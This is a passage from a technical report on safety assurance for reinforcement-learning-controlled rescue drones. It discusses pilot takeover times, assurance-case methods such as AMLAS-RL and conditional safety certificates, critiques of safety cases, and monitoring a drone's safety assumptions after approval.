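In the January 2025 collision mentioned earlier, a privately operated drone collided with a plane fighting the Palisades fire. Flight restrictions were in force at the time. According to the US Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, the operator launched the drone from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage, flew it more than 2.5 kilometres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The collision left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the plane's wing. The plane landed safely but then had to be taken out of service for repairs.

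The collision shows that hitting a low-flying aircraft is a realistic hazard for a drone at a fire. The restricted airspace didn't prevent it because one person ignored the restriction, and an operator who couldn't see the drone didn't avoid a large aircraft. The collision had nothing to do with learned control, however, and a single case is little evidence of how often an authorised drone would collide with an aircraft.

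The valley drone would have permission, a briefed crew and contact with the incident commander, which should make a collision much less likely. But it would weigh 9 kg, far more than a typical camera drone, so a collision could do more damage. The crew should treat reserved airspace as one protection among several and still assume that an unexpected aircraft may enter it.

### Can the pilot step in?

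Accident records give reasons to doubt that a supervising pilot is a reliable final protection, though developers often list one as such. When a Tekever AR3 stalled at Aberporth in April 2026, an observer noticed the problem and responded correctly by trying to deploy its parachute by remote control, but the AAIB reported that there wasn't enough time for the canopy to fill.

Human intervention can also make matters worse. In December 2025, a drone searching for a missing person near Durham at night started to return home because its battery was low. Someone cancelled the return and continued flying manually, and the drone then had a collision (AAIB, 2026). The short account doesn't establish that the automatic return would have ended safely, but it shows why a human's ability to override a drone doesn't necessarily make it safer.

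The largest body of evidence on how quickly a pilot could respond comes from cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. The expert pilots who raced Swift reacted in about 0.22 seconds, but they were already flying and had nothing else to do.

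If the pilot takes 2.7 seconds to take over, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 27 metres before it starts braking. By the safety filter's braking formula, it needs another 12.5 metres to stop, for a total of about 40 metres before any allowance for position error. At 15 m/s, the total is almost 70 metres. The dead branch in the earlier example was first detected 12 metres away, and a drone flying at 10 m/s would reach it in 1.2 seconds. Training cannot make a supervisor reliable in that time, so the safety filter has to keep the drone clear of trees.

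A helicopter first seen at 3.7 km leaves more time. In the earlier example, 34 seconds remained after an observer's warning, and the drone needed 20 of them to descend. The pilot therefore had 14 seconds to take over, which is enough for an average takeover of 2.7 seconds but not for one that takes 20. If the helicopter comes round a ridge a kilometre away, the two aircraft meet in 13 seconds. Even if the pilot reacts instantly, the drone can descend only 40 of its 60 metres in that time.

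These times assume that the pilot notices a failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

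The pilot in the valley is in the worst of those positions, doing a demanding search on the screen while supervising a policy that rarely fails. A more reliable policy could make the pilot worse at catching its mistakes. If the pilot missed two out of three failures, supervision would cut the accident rate by only a third, and by less if the pilot noticed some of the others too late.

When one person supervises several drones, a drone that needs attention may have to wait while the operator deals with another. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had people redirect simulated missiles in flight. Participants did about as well with 12 missiles as with 8, but clearly worse with 16. The missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional decisions about targets, so an operator could probably supervise fewer drones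 if they needed decisions more often.

Suppose one pilot supervises five search drones, and each drone sends 12 requests for help an hour that take 30 seconds each to handle. The pilot is then busy for half of every hour, so about half of new requests arrive while the pilot is handling another drone. A sixth drone would add only six minutes of work an hour on an ordinary day, but gusts or a helicopter would make all six send requests at once.

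None of these studies involved rescue crews flying drones, and the driving results are probably too optimistic for such crews. A driver feels the car swerve, but a drone pilot watches delayed video and may not see what is beside or behind the aircraft.

A supervising pilot can still notice that the policy keeps searching the same slope, relay an order to land, or end the flight before the weather turns, because each of these allows a minute or more. Anyone relying on faster interventions to show that a drone is safe should test them with ordinary crews during realistic searches, using unannounced failures, and report the slowest responses as well as the average. Showing that crews miss fewer than 1% of failures would take about 300 such failures with no misses, and crews who know they are being tested will watch more closely than usual.

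## Assembling the evidence into an assurance case

By this stage, the developer of the valley drone could have a policy trained under a limit, a safety filter, a few proofs, many simulated flights and some real ones. None of these alone shows that the flight is safe enough. An *assurance case* is the written argument that connects them. Engineers call it a *safety case* when it deals only with safety.

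### Claims, evidence and assumptions

One small part of the valley case could look like this:

- **Claim:** the drone stops before it hits a tree.
- **Evidence:** in sixty braking tests from 10 m/s, the drone always stopped within 12.5 metres.
- **Argument:** the filter starts braking 17.5 metres from a tree, which leaves 5 metres for delay and position error.
- **Assumption:** the sensor detects every tree at least 17.5 metres away.

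The claim could be false even if all sixty tests are sound, because the sensor might not detect a dead branch until the drone is 12 metres from it. If the assumption about detection range is written down, a reviewer can see what to check next.

Larger claims rest on smaller ones, so a full case is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that splits a claim, and rounded boxes for context. A diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

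SORA already requires the operator to gather claims and evidence in a comprehensive safety portfolio. An assurance case adds most on questions that the 17 safety objectives don't address, such as whether the training covered enough conditions.

### What counts as acceptably safe

The claim at the top of the tree is usually that the system is "acceptably safe". Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, split this into four claims for an RL system:

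1. Its current configuration is safe.
2. It can change to another configuration safely.
3. If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
4. That state is safe.

They had in mind a system that keeps learning in service and left the supporting evidence for later work. The valley policy is frozen, so its configuration changes only when control passes between the policy, the filter's backup and the pilot. The four claims still apply, but the last is the hardest to support because hovering is a safe state beside a tree but not in front of a helicopter.

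Bragg and Habli also ask who decides what is acceptable, since people disagree about how to weigh safety against privacy or liberty. For the valley flight, SORA gives numerical targets for people on the ground and in other aircraft, but not for the walker. Bragg and Habli warn that excessive safety constraints might reduce overall safety. A drone that lands whenever it is uncertain, for example, may come down on a ground team.

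They leave open how far an RL system should write and update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. A rescue drone should not do this at all, because a reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the system under review.

### AMLAS and what RL changes

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages, and the developer completes a template argument at the end of each. They wrote the guidance mainly for supervised learning and say only that RL "may also benefit" from it.

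Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the method and called the result AMLAS-RL:

| Stage | Work in AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet | None |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements, such as locating a pedestrian to within 5 pixels | Judge sequences of actions, so the requirements overlap with those for the whole system |
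| 3. Data | Specify and collect datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it and record the design choices | Record the reward and any separate cost as well |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its requirements | Look for dangerous behaviour that the reward doesn't reveal |
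| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the whole system and log its errors | Log the sequence of states around each error |

The third stage changes most, because an RL policy produces its own training data by acting in an environment. AMLAS has four tests for data, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator and the training plan. For the valley drone, *relevance* would require the simulated camera to have the same view, noise and delay as the real one. *Accuracy* would require the simulated drone to drift and brake like the real one. *Completeness* would require the simulation to include dead branches and gusts, and *balance* would require enough gusty flights for the policy to learn from.

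A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they work, so they can't tune the policy to the test. But the test is independent of the developers' simulator only if the verifiers use a different one.

The developer writes the reward in the fourth stage, but the reward also determines which situations the policy visits, and therefore the data that the third stage is meant to control. Imrie and colleagues plan to study this overlap. Until they do, a developer should repeat the checks from the third stage after every change to the reward.

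The most dangerous assumption in AMLAS is in its first stage, which takes the system's safety requirements as correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. If the hazard analysis omitted the helicopter, the valley policy could pass all six stages.

### The wheeled vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The vehicle had to reach a goal before its energy ran out while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. Its policy received 48 range readings and set the speed of each wheel.

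| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 steps | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

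The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but failed two of them when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage, and they did not carry out the sixth. This result is a good reason to include tests that start from dangerous positions, since the random trials did not reveal the problem.

The verdicts are more definite than the test results justify. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could be from about 57% to 63%, so the developers had not shown that it was at least 60%. The 57.6% result is also compatible with a vehicle that meets the requirement. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but the test results include only an average of 15.5 steps, and many missions could exceed 20 steps with that average.

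The published formulas also contain two errors. The reward subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The model checker's conditions swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal. These are probably misprints, since the vehicle rarely collided, but they are a good reason to record the reward where a second person can check it.

### What a drone would add

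The vehicle used by Imrie and colleagues exists only in a simulator, so they could say the simulator captures it perfectly. A drone developer has to support that claim with measurements of wind, braking and sensor faults. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, which would be the first test of this part of the method.

A ground vehicle can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a drone uses energy even to hover and can hurt people when it comes down. A drone may also have to avoid a helicopter approaching at 60 m/s, whereas the ground vehicle's obstacle is stationary.

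The required failure rates also differ widely. If each mission lasted half an hour, a collision on one mission in ten would mean 0.2 collisions per hour. That is 200 times the rate SAIL III allows for losses of control from all causes, so a few thousand trials would no longer be enough.

The first stage would also take more work on the drone. The vehicle's policy had complete control, so all three requirements applied to it directly. On the valley drone, the developer has to divide each requirement among the policy, the filter, the autopilot and the crew. Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements for the learned component when a conventional part backs it up. They also want developers to account for people's tendency to trust automation too much, which matters for any requirement that depends on the pilot.

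Published examples offer little help with this division. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists earlier uses of such methods on driving systems, including one on a small research car with RL components. According to Imrie and colleagues, that project applied only three AMLAS stages, after the component was finished.

### SAFE-RL's questions

Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) built another framework, SAFE-RL, through three rounds of design with RL experts. It starts with safety goals and divides them into subgoals. Developers then answer questions to provide the information behind each part of the argument, and evidence nodes link their answers to supporting material.

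An assurance case can include evidence on whether the system can detect that it has left the conditions it trained for. For the valley drone, the developer could fly it into thickening smoke and record how far it flies before its monitor raises an alarm. If the developer has no such record, everyone who reads the case can see the gap.

Dearstyne and colleagues describe three applications to small drones in their abstract, but the text lists two drone applications and one small ground vehicle. Two co-authors and one outside expert evaluated the framework by applying it to their own cases. They could judge whether the questions made sense, but three users, two of whom helped write the framework, can't show that it uncovers hazards other developers would miss. The work is still preliminary, and the team presented it as a three-minute poster, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness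 in Cyber-Physical Systems*.

SAFE-RL and AMLAS-RL would work well together because a developer could use AMLAS-RL to decide when to produce each piece of evidence and SAFE-RL's questions to look for gaps in that evidence.

### Certificates that the drone checks in flight

An ordinary safety case relies on assumptions fixed before take-off, but the weather may change after that. *Conditional safety certificates* (ConSerts) let software check some of those assumptions during the flight. Engineers decide in advance what the drone may do under each combination of conditions, and the drone checks which combination holds.

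In *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) used ConSerts on a team of three search drones. Each drone's certificate combines its navigation accuracy with a reliability estimate based on parts such as the battery and rotors. The best navigation level requires an error under 0.5 metres, while navigation with help from other drones requires one under 0.75 metres. Depending on the result, the drone continues, holds its position, returns or lands, or makes an emergency landing. Software for the whole mission then reassigns the search areas of any drone that has to stop.

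The study reports 91% availability and 99.8% search accuracy. Neither number says how often the drones would have an accident.

The availability figure comes from one scenario, in which a drone's battery overheated and fell from 80% to 40% charge after 250 seconds. Without the new software, the drone went straight back for a new battery, and availability was 80%. With the software, it kept flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, by which time the mission was over, and availability was about 91%.

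The higher figure therefore came from accepting more risk. If the estimate was right, about nine in ten drones in that condition would have failed by the end of the mission. The police drone in Poole hit a house after losing one of its two batteries, so a rescue team should be very reluctant to copy that threshold. The certificate could use a much lower threshold.

The 99.8% figure is the accuracy of the software that looks for people. At a high altitude, its estimated uncertainty exceeded the 90% threshold, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and accuracy rose to 99.8%. The study doesn't give the number of images or the number of people missed. If only one image in 500 showed a person, software that never reported anyone would also be 99.8% accurate.

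The study gives neither the number of accidents nor the flight hours needed to calculate an accident rate, and it doesn't test a controller trained by RL. Its most useful result for the valley drone concerns lost position. When an attacker's false messages pulled a drone off course, the software detected the messages, and another drone guided the affected one to a safe landing without satellite navigation.

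### A case for the valley flight

The table lists the best evidence a developer could realistically gather for each requirement of the valley flight. Most of this evidence would come from the filter, the crew and real flights, because the policy is the hardest part to assure.

| Requirement | Strongest evidence | Main assumption | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of people | Population data, plus test flights that limit the plausible rate of loss of control | People are spread out as the data suggest | Ground teams gather around the walker, where the reward also draws the drone |
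| Stay clear of obstacles | A filter based on measured braking distance, delay and detection range | The sensor detects each obstacle beyond the stopping distance | A thin branch or cable, or a tailwind above the assumed limit |
| Stay clear of the helicopter | Reserved airspace, an order to land, and timed drills with ordinary crews | The warning leaves time to react and 20 seconds to descend | A helicopter at 60 m/s comes round a ridge a kilometre away, which leaves 13 seconds if the drone is flying towards it at 15 m/s |
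| Stay inside the flight area | A boundary filter and an independent termination system, both tested in flight | The position error stays within the margin | Reflected signals shift every satellite receiver by the same distance |
| Handle a lost link | Test flights in which the crew cuts the link at awkward places | The route home is clear and the battery can cover it | A headwind faster than the drone, or a second backup that triggers at the same time |
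| Handle a lost position | Test flights without satellite navigation that end in a controlled landing | The drone notices that its position is wrong | A slow drift that passes every plausibility check |
| Detect leaving the operational design domain | Tests that cross each declared limit and time the alarm | The monitor measures what matters to the policy | Low sun, wet leaves and gusts, each within limits but never combined in training |
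| Control policy updates | An unchanged filter and autopilot, with all proofs and simulations rerun on the new network | The new policy creates no situations that the filter's tests left out | Retraining teaches the policy to approach trees faster or from new angles |

Newer filters could keep drones clear of obstacles without always assuming the worst wind. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone through a canyon while software estimated the disturbances acting on it and adjusted the safety check to match. This lets the drone fly closer to obstacles in calm air, but the margin then depends on recent measurements, which may be out of date when the drone passes a ridge and meets a stronger gust.

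A monitor for the operational design domain can compare recent camera images with the training images and raise an alarm when their statistics differ too much, as one tool in the multi-drone study does. This could detect snow or smoke, but it may miss a single power line because a few dark pixels barely change the statistics.

Policy updates need the most discipline because retraining can help a great deal. The forest study gave no results after retraining, but *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) reports that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. A rescue team would want that improvement, but the developer would still have to show that the new policy had not become worse in calm air. Senczyszyn and colleagues include such a re-evaluation in their hazard analysis.

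One way to make updates easier is to limit what any policy can do. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), engineers certify a library of controllers before training, and the policy only chooses among them. Any policy restricted to this library keeps the safety property, even after retraining. So far, the paper's demonstration covers only hovering. Flying a search among trees would need a much larger library and a model of the aircraft that stays accurate in gusts.

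The rows of the table are not independent. In a steep valley, bad weather could invalidate the rows on obstacles, the flight area, the link and the position within the same minute.

The failure rates also add up. Suppose the assumptions in five rows each fail once in 5,000 flight hours, and every failure leads to a loss of control. Each row is within the SAIL III allowance of one loss per thousand hours, but together they use all of it. The helicopter row must also meet the much stricter collision target.

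A rescue team can't write a safety case from scratch while someone is missing. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general safety case with blanks for the details of each drone and flight, from which software produces the specific version. A search team could use a similar template with blanks for wind, population and landing places. Someone must still check each new search area for hazards that the template has no blank for.

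### Cases that persuade their own authors

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, recalls that the safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not" and missed obvious risks. He blames, among other things, outsourcing, excessive length, a lack of input from operators and the prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. His review recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" instead.

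Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases since *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she adds that reviewers have this bias too. She also points out that civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, has some of the best accident statistics.

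Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call confirmation bias a credible concern and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. Two of the three also helped write AMLAS. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that Leveson shows the limits of safety cases without showing that they don't work. That is fair, but supporters still lack proof that safety cases work.

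The comparison with prescriptive rules is less useful for a learned controller because the rules Leveson prefers are based on historical precedent, and RL policies on rescue drones have almost no precedent. Developers should follow established standards for the battery, autopilot and radio. For the policy, they can realistically only make an explicit safety argument, rely on an unstated one, or not fly it.

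The best remedy for bias is to have somebody argue against the case. Engineers call a reason to doubt the case a *defeater*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which suggest that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. For example, a flight log showing that the valley drone struck a branch would rebut the claim about trees, while learning that all sixty braking tests took place in still air would undercut the support for that claim.

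*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting the search for defeaters as part of the case. It also describes a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is not safe. For the valley flight, someone other than the developer should write the countercase, preferably a person who has flown rescue helicopters.

Searching for defeaters can also become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which uses a small drone's battery as an example, warns that an unsystematic search suffers from the same confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) describes "confidence-inflating" defeaters that make a case look more rigorous than it is. It proposes recording the reason, underlying assumption and possible severity for each defeater, especially when the team dismisses it. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the team dismissed power lines because its map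 showed none.

### Who has time to check

Leveson also objects that regulators can't be experts in every type of argument an applicant might use, and that they would need far more staff. She cites offshore oil inspection, where Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

Drone authorities already face this problem. An industry interviewee in Unmanned Airspace's *Europe's drone industry "has dropped off the EASA priority list"* says that national authorities generally recognise their need for more resources, and that some have obtained them. Droneregler's *SORA*, a Danish guide, tells applicants to expect several rounds of comments from a caseworker. That caseworker may be able to assess a population map but not a reward function.

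The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) expects drone assessments to "outstrip our resource", according to its *Flightworthiness and SAIL Mark*, so it has created a type of approved outside organisation to do them. This adds reviewers, but few people understand both RL and flight safety. If applicants choose and pay their assessors, some applicants will look for a lenient one.

Independent review also works better when it starts early. *Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers usually arrive towards the end, when changing the design is expensive. The valley drone's reviewers should see the hazard analysis and the reward before training starts. At SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement on system safety, so the operator may have to arrange this review without being told to.

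Monitoring after approval is the other protection, because the case may be wrong even after a good review. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, shows how safe operation can gradually reduce the effect of this doubt. A simplified version uses two possible failure rates:

$$R=(1-q)\,\lambda_1+q\,\lambda_2$$

Here q is the probability that the case is wrong, λ₁ is the failure rate if it is right, and λ₂ is the rate if it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer gives the valley case a 10% chance of being wrong. If the rate is 0.0001 losses of control per hour when the case is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, R is about 0.0011. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the case is wrong, so a better simulation result for λ₁ would hardly change R.

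After 300 flight hours without a loss of control, the probability that the case is wrong falls to about 0.6%, and R falls to 0.00016. Both fall this quickly because the reviewer assumed that, if the case were wrong, the drone would lose control about once every 100 hours. A flaw that appears only in rare gusts would take much longer to detect.

The operator should therefore monitor the case's assumptions as well as accidents. The drone can log its position error, the wind, the distance at which it first detects each obstacle, and every filter intervention. If the sensor first detects a branch at 12 metres but the case depends on detection at 17.5 metres, the operator should reduce the speed limit or stop flying, even if the drone did not hit the branch.
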